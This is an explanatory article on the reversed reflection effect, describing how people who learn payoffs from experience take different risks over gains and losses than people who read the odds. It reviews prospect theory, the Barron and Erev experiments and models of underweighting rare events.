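# The reversed reflection effect: how risk attitudes change when people learn from experience

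## The reflection effect and the study of choices learned from feedback

Suppose someone can choose between a sure gain of 3 dollars and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4 dollars, with nothing otherwise. The mirror image is a choice between a sure loss of 3 dollars and an 80 percent chance of losing 4. Most people who read the two problems take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second, a pattern psychologists call the reflection effect. People who have to learn the same payoffs by trying the options gamble more often over gains and less often over losses than people who read the problems. In some experiments, as Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported in 2003, the difference is large enough to produce a reversed reflection effect, in which people take more risks over gains than over the matching losses.

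"Risk averse" and "risk seeking" are defined here by expected value, the average payoff of a gamble over many plays. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person has no preference. An 80 percent chance of 4 dollars has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.20 dollars, so someone who takes a sure 3 dollars instead gives up 20 cents on average to avoid the risk. Someone who chooses an 80 percent chance of losing 4 dollars over a sure loss of 3 dollars accepts an average loss that is 20 cents larger to avoid the certain one. The usual answers therefore show risk aversion over gains and risk seeking over losses.

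### Choices with stated odds

The best-known evidence comes from the 1979 article in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory. They asked people to choose between imaginary sums of money: a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a month's income for a typical household, or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory* (Laury and Holt, 2005) reports that 80 percent of people chose the sure 3,000 when the sums were gains, but 92 percent chose the gamble when they were losses.

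This result has held up well. Ruggeri (2020) and a large international team gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. In every country, preferences reversed when the sure gain of 3,000 became a sure loss. Yet reflection overall was the least reliable of the six effects they tested. When the choice was between a 20 percent chance of 4,000 and a 25 percent chance of 3,000, only 16 percent of the countries showed it. People split almost evenly on that problem for both gains and losses, so there was hardly any preference to reverse.

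Real money weakens the effect further. Laury and Holt gave people a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery (4.00 or 3.20 dollars) and a riskier one (7.70 or 0.20 dollars), with the chance of the larger amount rising from row to row, and then the same menu with losses instead of gains. When the payoffs were hypothetical, more than half of those who were risk averse over gains became risk seeking over losses. When the payoffs were real, the most common pattern was risk aversion over both gains and losses, though most people were still risk averse over gains and close to neutral over losses. The cash results are a reason not to treat 80 and 92 percent as the normal size of the effect, although Tversky and Kahneman thought that payment mattered little for choices of this sort.

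### Prospect theory and the worked example

Prospect theory has two parts. A value function converts each amount of money into a subjective value, counted as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually the person's current position. A probability weighting function converts each stated probability into a decision weight. For a gamble with a single non-zero outcome, the worth of the gamble is the weight times the value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the two functions these forms:

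v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

For losses the weighting function has the same shape, with a parameter δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

An exponent below 1 expresses diminishing sensitivity, the assumption that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less the further it is from zero. For example, the step from 0 to 100 dollars feels bigger than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. Tversky and Kahneman applied the same idea to probability, where sensitivity diminishes with distance from two boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 therefore has more effect than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. The resulting curve overweights small probabilities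 and underweights moderate and large ones. The remaining parameter, λ, represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to count about twice as much as a gain of the same size.

For the gains in the opening example, the calculation runs as follows.

- The safe option is worth 3^0.88 = 2.63.
- The value of 4 is 4^0.88 = 3.39, and the weight of an 80 percent chance is 0.607, so the risky option is worth 2.06.

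For gains, the safe option has the higher value. For losses, before applying the loss aversion factor λ, the safe option is worth −2.63. The weight of an 80 percent chance of loss is 0.669, which makes the risky option worth −2.27, so the gamble is now preferable. Multiplying both values by a λ of 2.25 gives −5.92 and −5.10, which does not change their order. Kahneman and Tversky asked about amounts in the thousands, but the order stays the same because multiplying every amount by 1,000 multiplies every value by the same factor.

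With these parameters, this result comes from the weighting function, not from the curved value function that textbook accounts often credit. An 80 percent chance of winning gets a weight of only 0.61, and the remaining 0.39 goes to the 20 percent chance of getting nothing, nearly double what that chance warrants. If people weighted the 80 percent chance correctly, the risky gain would be worth 0.8 × 3.39 = 2.71, a little more than the safe 2.63, and the theory would predict gambling over gains and caution over losses. If they instead kept the distorted weights but valued money in proportion to its amount, the risky gain would be worth 2.43 against a safe 3, and the risky loss −2.68 against a safe −3, so the theory would still predict the reflection effect.

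### Why the odds matter

Because the weighting function inflates small probabilities, prospect theory predicts a different pattern for long shots. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by offering their 25 students a series of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts, and working out from the answers the sure amount that each student treated as equal to the gamble. These are the medians for gambles on 100 dollars:

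| Chance of the 100 dollars | Expected value | Sure gain equal to the gamble | Sure loss equal to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 36 | 42 |
| 95% | 95 | 78 | 84 |

At a 5 percent chance, the typical student valued a possible win at almost three times its expected value, and would accept a sure loss of up to 8 dollars to avoid a risk with an average loss of 5 dollars. The typical student was therefore risk seeking for gains and risk averse for losses. At 50 and 95 percent, the typical student was risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. The students' choices were risk seeking 78 percent of the time for gains with a chance of 10 percent or less, and 10 percent of the time for gains with a chance of at least 50 percent. For losses with the same chances, the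 figures were 20 and 87 percent.

"The reflection effect" therefore refers to the pattern for medium and high probabilities. When the probability of winning or losing is low, people who read the odds already take more risk over gains than over losses, which prospect theory explains. The findings from experience are surprising because the reversal appears in problems such as a choice between 3 for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4, where choices from description strongly show the opposite pattern.

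Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2005), in *Reflections on Gains and Losses*, point out that putting a minus sign in front of every amount turns gains into losses and, unless the odds are even, also changes whether the rare outcome is the good one or the bad one. In the opening example, the 20 percent event is bad news in the gain version (getting nothing) but good news in the loss version (losing nothing). A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the sign of the amounts, from whether the rare event is good or bad, or from both.

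Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre used real money to separate the effect of facing losses rather than gains from the effect of how likely the bad outcome was. They used chances of 20 and 80 percent and seven amounts from about 3 to 100 dollars, and the sure amount always equalled the gamble's expected value. Because experimenters cannot just take money from volunteers, people in the first loss condition earned cash in a quiz and returned four months later to risk it. By then, most of them regarded the money as their own. People gambled more when gains were turned into losses, and by a similar amount when the bad outcome was made the likely one. With an 80 percent chance of the larger amount, the two effects added up and produced the usual reflection effect. With a 20 percent chance, they worked in opposite directions, and risk taking did not differ significantly between gains and losses. This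 result is weaker than the fourfold pattern, which predicts that the reflection effect reverses at low probabilities.

### Learning the payoffs from experience

All of these are decisions from description, in which the problem states the outcomes and their probabilities. Outside the laboratory, weather forecasts and drug-package inserts give people this kind of information. But people aren't told the odds before they cross a busy street or go on a date. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, use the term decisions from experience for such choices, where people know only what they have seen happen.

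In the standard laboratory version, a person sees two unmarked buttons on a screen, and each click produces a random draw from the payoffs the experimenter has assigned to that button. One button might always give 3, while the other gives 4 on 80 percent of clicks and 0 on the rest. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) distinguish three procedures in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*.

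- **Sampling.** The person clicks both buttons without winning or losing anything, then makes one choice that counts.
- **Partial feedback.** Every click counts from the start, and the person sees only the payoff of the chosen button.
- **Full feedback.** Every click counts, and after each one the person also sees what the other button would have paid.

The procedures differ in whether people may have to give up payoffs to learn about the options. Under partial feedback, people who click the unfamiliar button may miss a better payoff, so they must balance learning more against using what they already know. Sampling removes that conflict, although people decide when to stop and may stop early. With full feedback, people don't need to click a button to learn about it.

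People also tend to search more when they face losses. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, examined 198 people who made 100 choices per problem with partial feedback. Of these, 63 percent switched between the buttons more often in loss problems than in gain problems, and 35 percent did the opposite. The difference was small on any one trial and faded over time. Still, the outcomes people see before settling on a button may not be equally informative in a loss problem and its matching gain problem, which complicates comparisons between the two. Extra searching was not associated with greater avoidance of losses in other problems, so it is unlikely to explain a reversal by itself.

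Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, summarise what Hertwig and colleagues found when people chose between 3 and an 80 percent chance of 4, with one group reading the odds and another sampling the payoffs. The sampling group took the risky option much more often than the reading group for gains and much less often for losses. Differences between reading and sampling are common. Hertwig and Wulff put the average gap at 18.7 percentage points in sampling studies that compare a safe option with a risky one, and at 22.7 points under partial feedback. These averages measure how far the choices differ in the apparent weight of the rare outcome, so comparing gains with losses requires a different measure.

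### Measuring the reversal

Ludvig and Spetch measure the reflection effect with a reflection score, the share of risky choices over losses minus the share over gains. A positive score indicates the standard reflection effect, and a negative score indicates the reversal. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, 92 percent of people gambled over losses and 20 percent over gains, for a score of +72 points. Each person answered once, so these percentages are shares of people. In experiments with repeated choices, each participant has their own share of risky choices, so researchers can compute a score for each person and compare the averages.

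The score measures the difference between the two shares but not their levels. If people gamble 60 percent of the time over gains and 40 percent over losses, the score is −20 and the reversal is full, because the majority choice is the risky option for gains and the safe option for losses. If they gamble 45 percent of the time over gains and 25 percent over losses, the score is again −20, but the reversal is only relative, because they mostly avoid the risky option for both gains and losses. The standard effect can also be only relative. Laury and Holt's cash results show a clear difference between gains and losses, but no majority seeking risk over losses.

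Expected value can also distort the score. In the opening problem, the gamble is slightly better on average than the safe option for gains (3.20 against 3) and slightly worse for losses (−3.20 against −3). A risk-neutral person who learned which button had the better average outcome, and always pressed it, would take every gamble over gains and none over losses, and so would score −100.

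## What Barron and Erev found in 2003

Drivers repeatedly choose routes and speeds without knowing the odds of a delay or a crash, and they give most of these choices little thought. Barron and Erev (2003) studied choices of this kind in the laboratory in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. Each choice matters little, but their combined effect can be large. Fujikawa and Oda (2004) recount in *Bayesian Updating in Experiment* that Barron and Erev gave driving as one example, noting that traffic accidents cost the United States more than 100 billion dollars a year and that many of them result partly from unwise small decisions.

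### The experiment

Barron and Erev used the two-button task with partial feedback. Participants knew they would choose many times, but they didn't know what either button paid or how often.

Barron and Erev borrowed the choice between 3 and an 80 percent chance of 4 from Kahneman and Tversky, with points in place of thousands of pounds, and added others. Three of their gain problems had a matching loss problem. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, gives the averages over 48 people and 400 trials:

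| Safe option or risky option | Risky choices, gains | Risky choices, losses | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for sure, or 80% chance of 4 | 63% | 40% | −23 |
| 9 for sure, or 90% chance of 10 | 56% | 37% | −19 |
| 3 for sure, or 10% chance of 32 | 28% | 60% | +32 |

These percentages are shares of choices, so 63 percent means that the average participant pressed the risky button about 252 times out of 400. The reflection effect fully reversed in the 3-or-4 and 9-or-10 problems, but the 3-or-32 problem produced the standard effect.

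Sources disagree on two of the figures. For the loss version of 3-or-4, Blavatskyy gives 60 percent for the gamble, but Erev, Ert and Yechiam (2008), in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions*, give 40 percent, and only that figure fits Blavatskyy's argument. For the gain version of 3-or-32, Blavatskyy gives 28 percent, while Fujikawa and Oda and Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) report 24. The lower figure would raise the score from +32 to +36.

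Erev and colleagues say their figures cover only the first 100 trials. For the 3-or-4 and 3-or-32 problems, these figures are within a point of the 400-trial averages, so the pattern seems to have appeared early and lasted.

### Could people just have learned which button paid more?

In the 3-or-4 problem, the risky gain and the safe loss are also the better options on average, and the experiment was long enough for people to discover this. After 400 presses of the gain gamble, there is about a 99 percent chance that its average payoff so far is above 3. The reversal in this problem could therefore simply be people learning, imperfectly, to maximise their payoff.

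That explanation doesn't work for the 9-or-10 problem. A 90 percent chance of 10 is worth exactly 9 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either button, for gains or for losses. Yet people gambled 56 percent of the time over gains and 37 percent of the time over losses, a difference of 19 points. Most of that difference comes from the losses, where the rate was 13 points below half, compared with 6 points above half for gains.

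It is doubtful that the 56 percent reflects a taste for risk, because individuals differ widely in this kind of task. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the gain version of 3-or-4 with 42 students in Kyoto. Eight pressed the risky button on fewer than 5 percent of trials, and five pressed it on more than 90 percent. With that much variation, an average over 48 people has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so 56 percent is compatible with indifference. The 19-point gap between gains and losses is harder to attribute to chance. If two separate groups of 48 had faced the two versions, the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points. The 9-or-10 problem is therefore good evidence for a relative reversal and weaker evidence for a full one.

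The 3-or-32 problem is also evidence, though weaker, against learning to maximise. Its gamble has the same average as the one in 3-or-4, so a maximiser would choose the same way in both problems, but people made opposite choices. However, the average of this gamble is very hard to learn because it depends on wins that come only once in ten presses. Fujikawa and Oda calculated that a person would have to try it some 10,000 times to have a 98 percent chance of recognising that it beats a sure 3, so the participants may have been trying to maximise and failing.

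### The fourfold pattern, reversed

When the gain was unlikely, people took the safe 3 points on 72 percent of trials, and when the loss was unlikely, they gambled on 60 percent. Experience therefore did not make people more willing to gamble for gains in general.

Barron and Erev's participants thus leaned the opposite way from Tversky and Kahneman's fourfold pattern in all four cases. The reversed reflection effect is the part of this reversal that involves likely gains and losses. When gains and losses are unlikely, learning from experience produces the ordinary reflection effect.

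As Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre pointed out, turning gains into losses also switches the rare outcome between good and bad. The 3-or-4 and 3-or-32 problems together allow a rough separation of the two changes. These are the same four shares of risky choices as before, arranged by whether the gamble's rare outcome is the bad one or the good one:

| Rare outcome of the gamble | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
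| Bad | 63% (a rare 0 among 4s) | 60% (a rare −32 among 0s) |
| Good | 28% (a rare 32 among 0s) | 40% (a rare 0 among −4s) |

Averaged over the two rows, people gambled 46 percent of the time over gains and 50 percent over losses. Averaged over the two columns, they gambled 62 percent of the time when the rare outcome was bad and 34 percent when it was good. Whether the rare outcome was good or bad therefore mattered far more than whether the points were gains or losses. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the 32-point gamble has a less likely rare outcome (10 percent rather than 20) and a much larger prize. Blavatskyy describes the same pattern as the majority choosing whichever option was more likely to give the better result on a given trial.

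### Certainty and loss aversion

Barron and Erev also found a reversed certainty effect. Under standard expected utility theory, dividing both chances of winning by four should not change anyone's preference. But when Kahneman and Tversky's readers chose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 20 percent chose the larger prize. When the chances were cut to 25 and 20 percent, 65 percent chose it. Certainty had made the smaller prize more attractive. With feedback, the same change lowered the share choosing the larger prize from 63 percent to 51 percent. This result is less secure than the others because the share rose among Fujikawa's students, from 48 percent to 55 percent, as it had among Kahneman and Tversky's readers.

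Barron and Erev thought loss aversion was the one familiar effect that still held when people learned from experience. They used a 200-trial task modelled on the choice between bonds and stocks. The safe button gave about 25 points on average and never produced a loss, while the risky button gave 100 on average but often produced a loss. People pressed the safe button 70 percent of the time. When Barron and Erev added about 1,200 points to every payoff, which nearly eliminated losses, that figure fell to 49 percent.

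Erev later doubted this reading. He and his colleagues had 45 students choose repeatedly between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 points. The students took the gamble about half the time, more often than loss-averse people should. The dispute does not affect the reversal, because loss aversion does not change which option people prefer when both involve only losses.

### Reading and sampling compared directly

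Barron and Erev's participants earned points on hundreds of trials, while Kahneman and Tversky's answered a question once about imaginary money, so comparing the two groups mixes several differences. Hertwig and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving six of Barron and Erev's problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa.

Half of the students read the payoffs and odds, and the other half learned them by sampling. Each student answered three of the six problems, so every percentage in the results stands for 25 people. All the students received 4.50 dollars for turning up and 2 cents for each point they won. The problems included two of the matched pairs:

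| Problem | Group | Risky choices, gains | Risky choices, losses | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for sure, or 80% chance of 4 | Reading | 36% | 72% | +36 |
| 3 for sure, or 80% chance of 4 | Sampling | 88% | 44% | −44 |
| 3 for sure, or 10% chance of 32 | Reading | 48% | 36% | −12 |
| 3 for sure, or 10% chance of 32 | Sampling | 20% | 72% | +52 |

The readers showed the reflection effect for 3-or-4 and a weak reversal for 3-or-32, roughly as prospect theory predicts. The samplers showed the opposite pattern in both cases. All four differences between readers and samplers were statistically significant.

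The drop from 88 to 44 percent is strong evidence that samplers took more risk over gains than over losses in the 3-or-4 problem. The evidence that they were risk averse over losses is weak, because 44 percent is only 11 of 25 people. If two more had gambled, a majority would have taken the risk over losses too, and the reversal would have been relative rather than full.

Hertwig and colleagues did not include the 9-or-10 problem, so the 3-or-4 result is again open to the objection that people had merely found the better option. But in 3-or-32, most samplers chose the option that was worse on average. Only 20 percent took the gamble in the gain version, where it had the higher average gain, and only 28 percent took the sure loss in the loss version, where it was better on average than the gamble. Few could have known which option was better, because the median number of clicks across both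 buttons was 15.

This experiment mainly shows that the reversal can appear even when people do not make the same choice hundreds of times with something at stake each time. The samplers made only one choice that counted in each problem, yet across the six problems their choices followed Barron and Erev's closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Their choices were also more extreme, with scores of −44 and +52, compared with −23 and +32 in Barron and Erev's data. Exploration is a plausible reason for the difference. Blavatskyy suggests that Barron and Erev's participants had to use some of their trials to find out what the buttons did, and such clicks pull each option's share of choices towards half. Samplers explore before the choice that counts, so their exploratory clicks are not included in the shares.

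The reversed certainty effect was also stronger here. When both chances of winning were divided by four, the share choosing the larger prize fell from 88 to 44 percent among samplers and rose from 36 to 64 percent among readers.

### Replications and pooled data

Fujikawa repeated the experiment in Kyoto and found weaker evidence for a full reversal. The students made 400 choices per problem under partial feedback and were paid about a quarter of a US cent per point. They chose the 80 percent chance of 4 on 48 percent of trials, compared with 63 percent in Barron and Erev's data. That is not a majority, but it is still well above the 20 percent of Kahneman and Tversky's readers who took the equivalent gamble. Fujikawa did not test losses, so the study gives no reflection score.

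Fujikawa attributes the lower figure to the hot stove effect, in which people who get a few bad outcomes from a button stop pressing it and so never discover that they were unlucky. This may well have happened, but it does not explain why the two studies differ, because Barron and Erev's participants had the same limited feedback.

In Fujikawa and Oda's experiments, 33 students read two possible versions of each problem and had to work out from feedback which one they were playing. In one version of the 3-or-4 problem, the chance of 4 was 80 percent, and in the other it was 90 or 70. When the real chance was 80 percent, the students took the gamble on 56 percent of trials in one experiment and 54 percent in the other. Reading the descriptions made a much bigger difference in the 3-or-32 problem. The students took that gamble on 52 and 46 percent of trials, compared with 22 percent for the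 people in Fujikawa's study, who had no description.

The 3-or-32 problem produced a strong, ordinary reflection effect in both Barron and Erev's experiment and Hertwig and colleagues'. A 2021 review, *The description–experience gap*, therefore overgeneralizes in stating that studies have repeatedly found the opposite of the reflection effect in decisions from experience.

The largest collection of evidence is in Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), which draws on 28 publications. It covers the gap between reading and experience, which can be large without producing a reversal. Hertwig and Wulff give an average gap of 18.7 points for sampling studies with a safe and a risky option. If experience moved choices by that much in a problem like 3-or-4, people would gamble 18.7 points more often over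 gains and 18.7 points less often over losses, so the reflection score would fall by about 37. That would reduce the +36 of Hertwig and colleagues' readers to almost exactly zero, but the +72 in Kahneman and Tversky's study would still leave a clear reflection effect.

Hertwig and colleagues found a gap of 36 points, about twice the average. An average gap is enough to weaken or cancel the reflection effect, but a clear reversal requires a larger gap or a group of readers whose reflection effect was small to begin with.

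## Underweighting of rare events as the explanation

Barron and Erev's participants gambled far more often when the gamble's rare outcome was bad than when it was good. The usual explanation is that people who learn from experience underweight rare events, choosing as if an unlikely outcome were even less likely than it is. This claim is about choices rather than beliefs, since, as Hertwig and colleagues point out, someone could estimate the odds correctly and still choose this way.

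In the 3-or-4 problem, the rare event is the zero. When the amounts are gains, people who ignore it compare 4 with 3 and gamble. When the amounts are losses, they compare −4 with −3 and choose the sure loss, which produces the reversed reflection effect. In the 3-or-32 problem, the rare event is the 32. People who ignore it compare 0 with a sure gain or loss of 3, so they take the sure gain but gamble rather than accept the sure loss, which is the ordinary reflection effect.

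Slightly underweighting the rare event can be enough to produce these choices. If people value points in proportion to their number, they prefer the sure 3 to the chance of 32 once they give the 32 a weight below 9.4 percent, compared with its true 10. In the 9-or-10 problem, any weight on the zero below its true 10 percent favours the gamble with gains and the sure option with losses. The 3-or-4 problem is less informative, because the gamble with gains stays ahead until the zero gets a weight above 25 percent. The reversal there requires only that people stop overweighting the zero.

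Researchers disagree about why experience would have this effect. People may have encountered the rare event too few times, they may rely on the latest outcomes, or they may base each choice on a few outcomes recalled from a longer record.

### Too few encounters with the rare event

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed Hertwig and colleagues' data and argued that sampling error explains the apparent underweighting. Short runs of clicks usually contain fewer rare events than the true probabilities imply. On this view, people treat the proportions they have seen much as prospect theory predicts, so no new theory of choice is needed.

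The statistical part of this argument is sound. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 percent event, about 392 will see the event fewer than the expected two times, and 323 will see it more than twice. Their participants drew far fewer times. In the gain version of 3-or-32, the median person drew from the gamble seven times, and 18 of 25 never saw the 32.

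Choices also varied with how often people had seen the rare outcome. Of the 19 people who saw the 32 less often than its probability implied, 1 took the gamble, compared with 4 of the other 6. In the loss version, all 12 people who saw the −32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

In the 3-or-4 problem, where the samplers showed the full reversal, 49 of the 50 samplers across the gain and loss versions drew the zero less often than its true probability of 20 percent. With any fixed number of clicks, chance should lead at most 80 percent of people to do so, and Hertwig and colleagues do not explain the excess. Seeing too few zeros makes the gamble look better for gains and worse for losses, so sampling error probably accounts for a good part of the samplers' reflection score of −44.

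Sampling error can't account for Barron and Erev's result, because their average participant tried the gain gamble in 3-or-4 often enough to get zero about 50 times. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart removed sampling error from the sampling procedure by having people draw 40 times from each option without replacement, so everyone saw the rare event exactly as often as its probability implied. The gap between reading and experience shrank markedly but did not disappear. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

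### Recent outcomes

Someone who has met a rare event many times may still give it little weight if the latest outcomes dominate, because a rare event has usually not happened lately. Barron and Erev's own learning model relied on this kind of recency. In a simple model of the same type, a person keeps one running value for each button and updates it after every payoff:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff

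The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1, only the last payoff counts, and the gamble in 3-or-4 looks better than a sure 3 after 80 percent of trials. If α is 0.2 and the gamble's running value is 3.2, a zero lowers the value to 2.56, and two 4s in a row bring it back above 3.

Hertwig and colleagues found some support for recency among their samplers. They split each person's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. Predictions from the later half were correct for 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half.

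The pattern differs when people choose repeatedly. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes data from 128 people who chose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, large gain or loss, and saw what both options paid. If recency drove their choices, a rare loss should have put people off most strongly immediately afterward. But people were least likely to choose in line with the rare outcome three trials after it, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 trials after it. Recency may therefore matter when people sample a few times before a single choice, but not explain their choices over hundreds of trials.

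Erev attributes the delay to people looking for past occasions that resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble pays 1 on 90 percent of trials and −10 on the rest, and people judge resemblance by the last three payoffs. On trial 64, someone who has just seen three 1s has about 44 similar occasions to draw on. Someone who has just seen a loss among the last three payoffs has fewer than five, and it may well be that none of them was followed by a loss. People who look for similar cases therefore rely on a small sample even when their full record is long.

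### A few remembered outcomes

According to the reliance-on-small-samples hypothesis, people choose the option that did better in a handful of remembered outcomes. Most such samples don't include a rare event. If the event has a probability of 20 percent, most samples of up to 3 outcomes miss it. The limit rises to 6 outcomes at 10 percent and 13 at 5 percent.

Erev and colleagues built the hypothesis into their 2008 model, the explorative sampler. On some trials, the simulated person explores by pressing a button at random. On the others, the person recalls a few past payoffs from each button and presses the button whose recalled payoffs have the better average. The number of payoffs recalled varies from trial to trial, and every number from 1 to a set maximum is equally likely. A maximum of 6 fitted the data best.

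A simplified version of the model, which leaves out exploration and assumes that the person's record matches the true odds, can be worked out by hand. The safe button always averages 3, so how often the model predicts the gamble depends only on how often a sample from the gamble averages more than 3.

- **One to three payoffs, 4 at 80 percent.** The gamble looks better only if the sample contains no zero. The chances are 0.8, 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.8³ = 0.51.
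- **Four payoffs.** Four 4s have a chance of 0.41. Three 4s and a zero, also with a chance of 0.41, average exactly 3. Splitting that tie gives 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61.
- **Five or six payoffs.** The gamble still looks better with one zero, because the average is 3.2 or 3.33, but not with two. The chances are 0.74 and 0.66.

For 32 at 10 percent, a single win is enough at each of these sample sizes, since even six payoffs with one 32 among them average 5.33. The chance of at least one win in k draws is 1 − 0.9^k.

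| Payoffs recalled | Gamble chosen, 4 at 80% | Gamble chosen, 32 at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% |
| 4 | 61% | 34% |
| 5 | 74% | 41% |
| 6 | 66% | 47% |
| Average | 66% | 30% |

Turning gains into losses reverses every comparison, so the simplified model predicts that people will take the 80 percent chance of losing 4 on 34 percent of trials and the 10 percent chance of losing 32 on 70 percent. The next table compares these predictions with those of the full explorative sampler and with the choices of Barron and Erev's participants.

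| Gamble | Simplified model | Explorative sampler | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 80% | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| −4 at 80% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| 32 at 10% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| −32 at 10% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Both versions predict the reversal for 3-or-4 and the ordinary effect for 3-or-32, without assuming that people treat gains and losses differently. The explorative sampler also reproduces the reversed certainty effect. When both chances of winning are divided by four, its predicted share of choices for the larger prize falls from 60 to 54 percent. Erev and colleagues chose the parameters to fit 54 sets of results that included these problems, so the agreement is not an independent test.

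The simplified model is less accurate on the 9-or-10 problem, which was not among the 54. For gains, a sample of up to six payoffs favours the gamble only if it contains no zero, so the model predicts 70 percent gambling for gains and 30 percent for losses. Barron and Erev observed 56 and 37 percent. The model gets the direction right, but its predicted reflection score of −40 is about twice the observed −19. Adding random presses on 8 percent of trials, the level to which exploration eventually falls in the fitted model, lowers predicted gambling for gains only to 69 percent.

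The same arithmetic predicts a 70 percent rate of gambling when people choose between a 90 percent chance of 1,001 and a sure 1,000, which is hard to believe. The explorative sampler avoids this by moving each remembered payoff 30 percent of the way towards the button's average payoff so far. A remembered 1,001 then counts as about 971, so the sure 1,000 looks better. In this model, people therefore rely heavily on a few outcomes, but the others still have some influence.

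### Choosing what usually pays more

Blavatskyy argues that explaining the majority choices doesn't require a learning model. His rule is to choose the option more likely to pay more on any given trial. A gamble that pays 4 on 80 percent of trials usually beats a sure 3, but one that pays 32 on 10 percent of trials usually doesn't.

The rule matches the majority choice, or the lack of one, in all eight of Barron and Erev's problems with a fixed list of payoffs. One problem offered a choice between a 20 percent chance of 4 and a 25 percent chance of 3. The first option pays more on the 20 percent of trials when it pays 4. The second pays more when it pays 3 and the first pays nothing, which also happens on 20 percent of trials (0.25 × 0.8). The rule therefore predicts indifference, and people split 51 to 49.

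Blavatskyy's rule predicts only which option the majority will choose, not how large the majority will be. It also doesn't account for how much more one option pays than the other. Offered a sure 3 or a 40 percent chance of 4,000, someone following the rule would take the 3. The simplified small-sample model predicts that people take that gamble 76 percent of the time, because most samples of two or more contain a win. Barron and Erev's problems include no such case, so the rule's success there can't show that people ignore the size of payoffs. With a sample of one, the small-sample model favours the same option as the rule, so the eight majorities are also poor evidence about how people reach their choices.

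### Small samples or a short-sighted minority

A group could also appear to underweight rare events, on average, if a third of its members responded only to the last payoff and the rest used their whole record. Spektor and Wulff drew roughly this conclusion in 2021 from the choices of 246 online workers, who chose 100 times per task among three buttons and saw what each one paid. Two of the buttons had a 3 or 6 percent chance of losing 20 points. Spektor and Wulff fitted the running-value model to each person and classed 32 percent as myopic, with an α of at least 0.85. Most of the others had an α close to zero.

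Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, tested this interpretation on the same data. They compared the running-value model with a model that draws a random sample of past trials. Both models assume that people sometimes choose at random, at a rate estimated separately for each person and model. The researchers used each person's choices in some tasks to predict that person's choices in another. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people, or 64 percent.

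The two models differed mainly in the recency effect they predicted. In the two groups where Spektor and Wulff had found the clearest individual differences, people were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option after a trial on which it had paid best. The sampling model came close to this figure, while the running-value model predicted 41 points. The running-value model also predicted that individuals would split into two groups, which the data did not show.

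This is good evidence against a strongly myopic minority, but weaker evidence that people sample from memory. Participants repeated their previous choice on about 80 percent of trials, far more often than either model predicted. In simulations, Erev and colleagues found that ignoring this habit badly distorts the running-value model's estimates but hardly affects the sampling model's. Some of the sampling model's advantage may therefore come from being less sensitive to a habit that both models leave out.

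"Small" also covers a range of sample sizes. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi fitted one sample size to each of the three groups in the data and got 20, 20 and 10, well above the maximum of 6 in the explorative sampler. A sample of 20 is still small for a 3 percent event, because it misses the event more than half the time.

Erev, Ert and colleagues (2023), in *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization*, ran a larger, preregistered comparison with 120 new tasks. The best predictions came from models that approximate people trying to rely on their most similar past experiences. Treating sample size as a stable trait of each person made the predictions worse, which counts against dividing people into permanently short-sighted and far-sighted groups.

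### Feedback when people also know the odds

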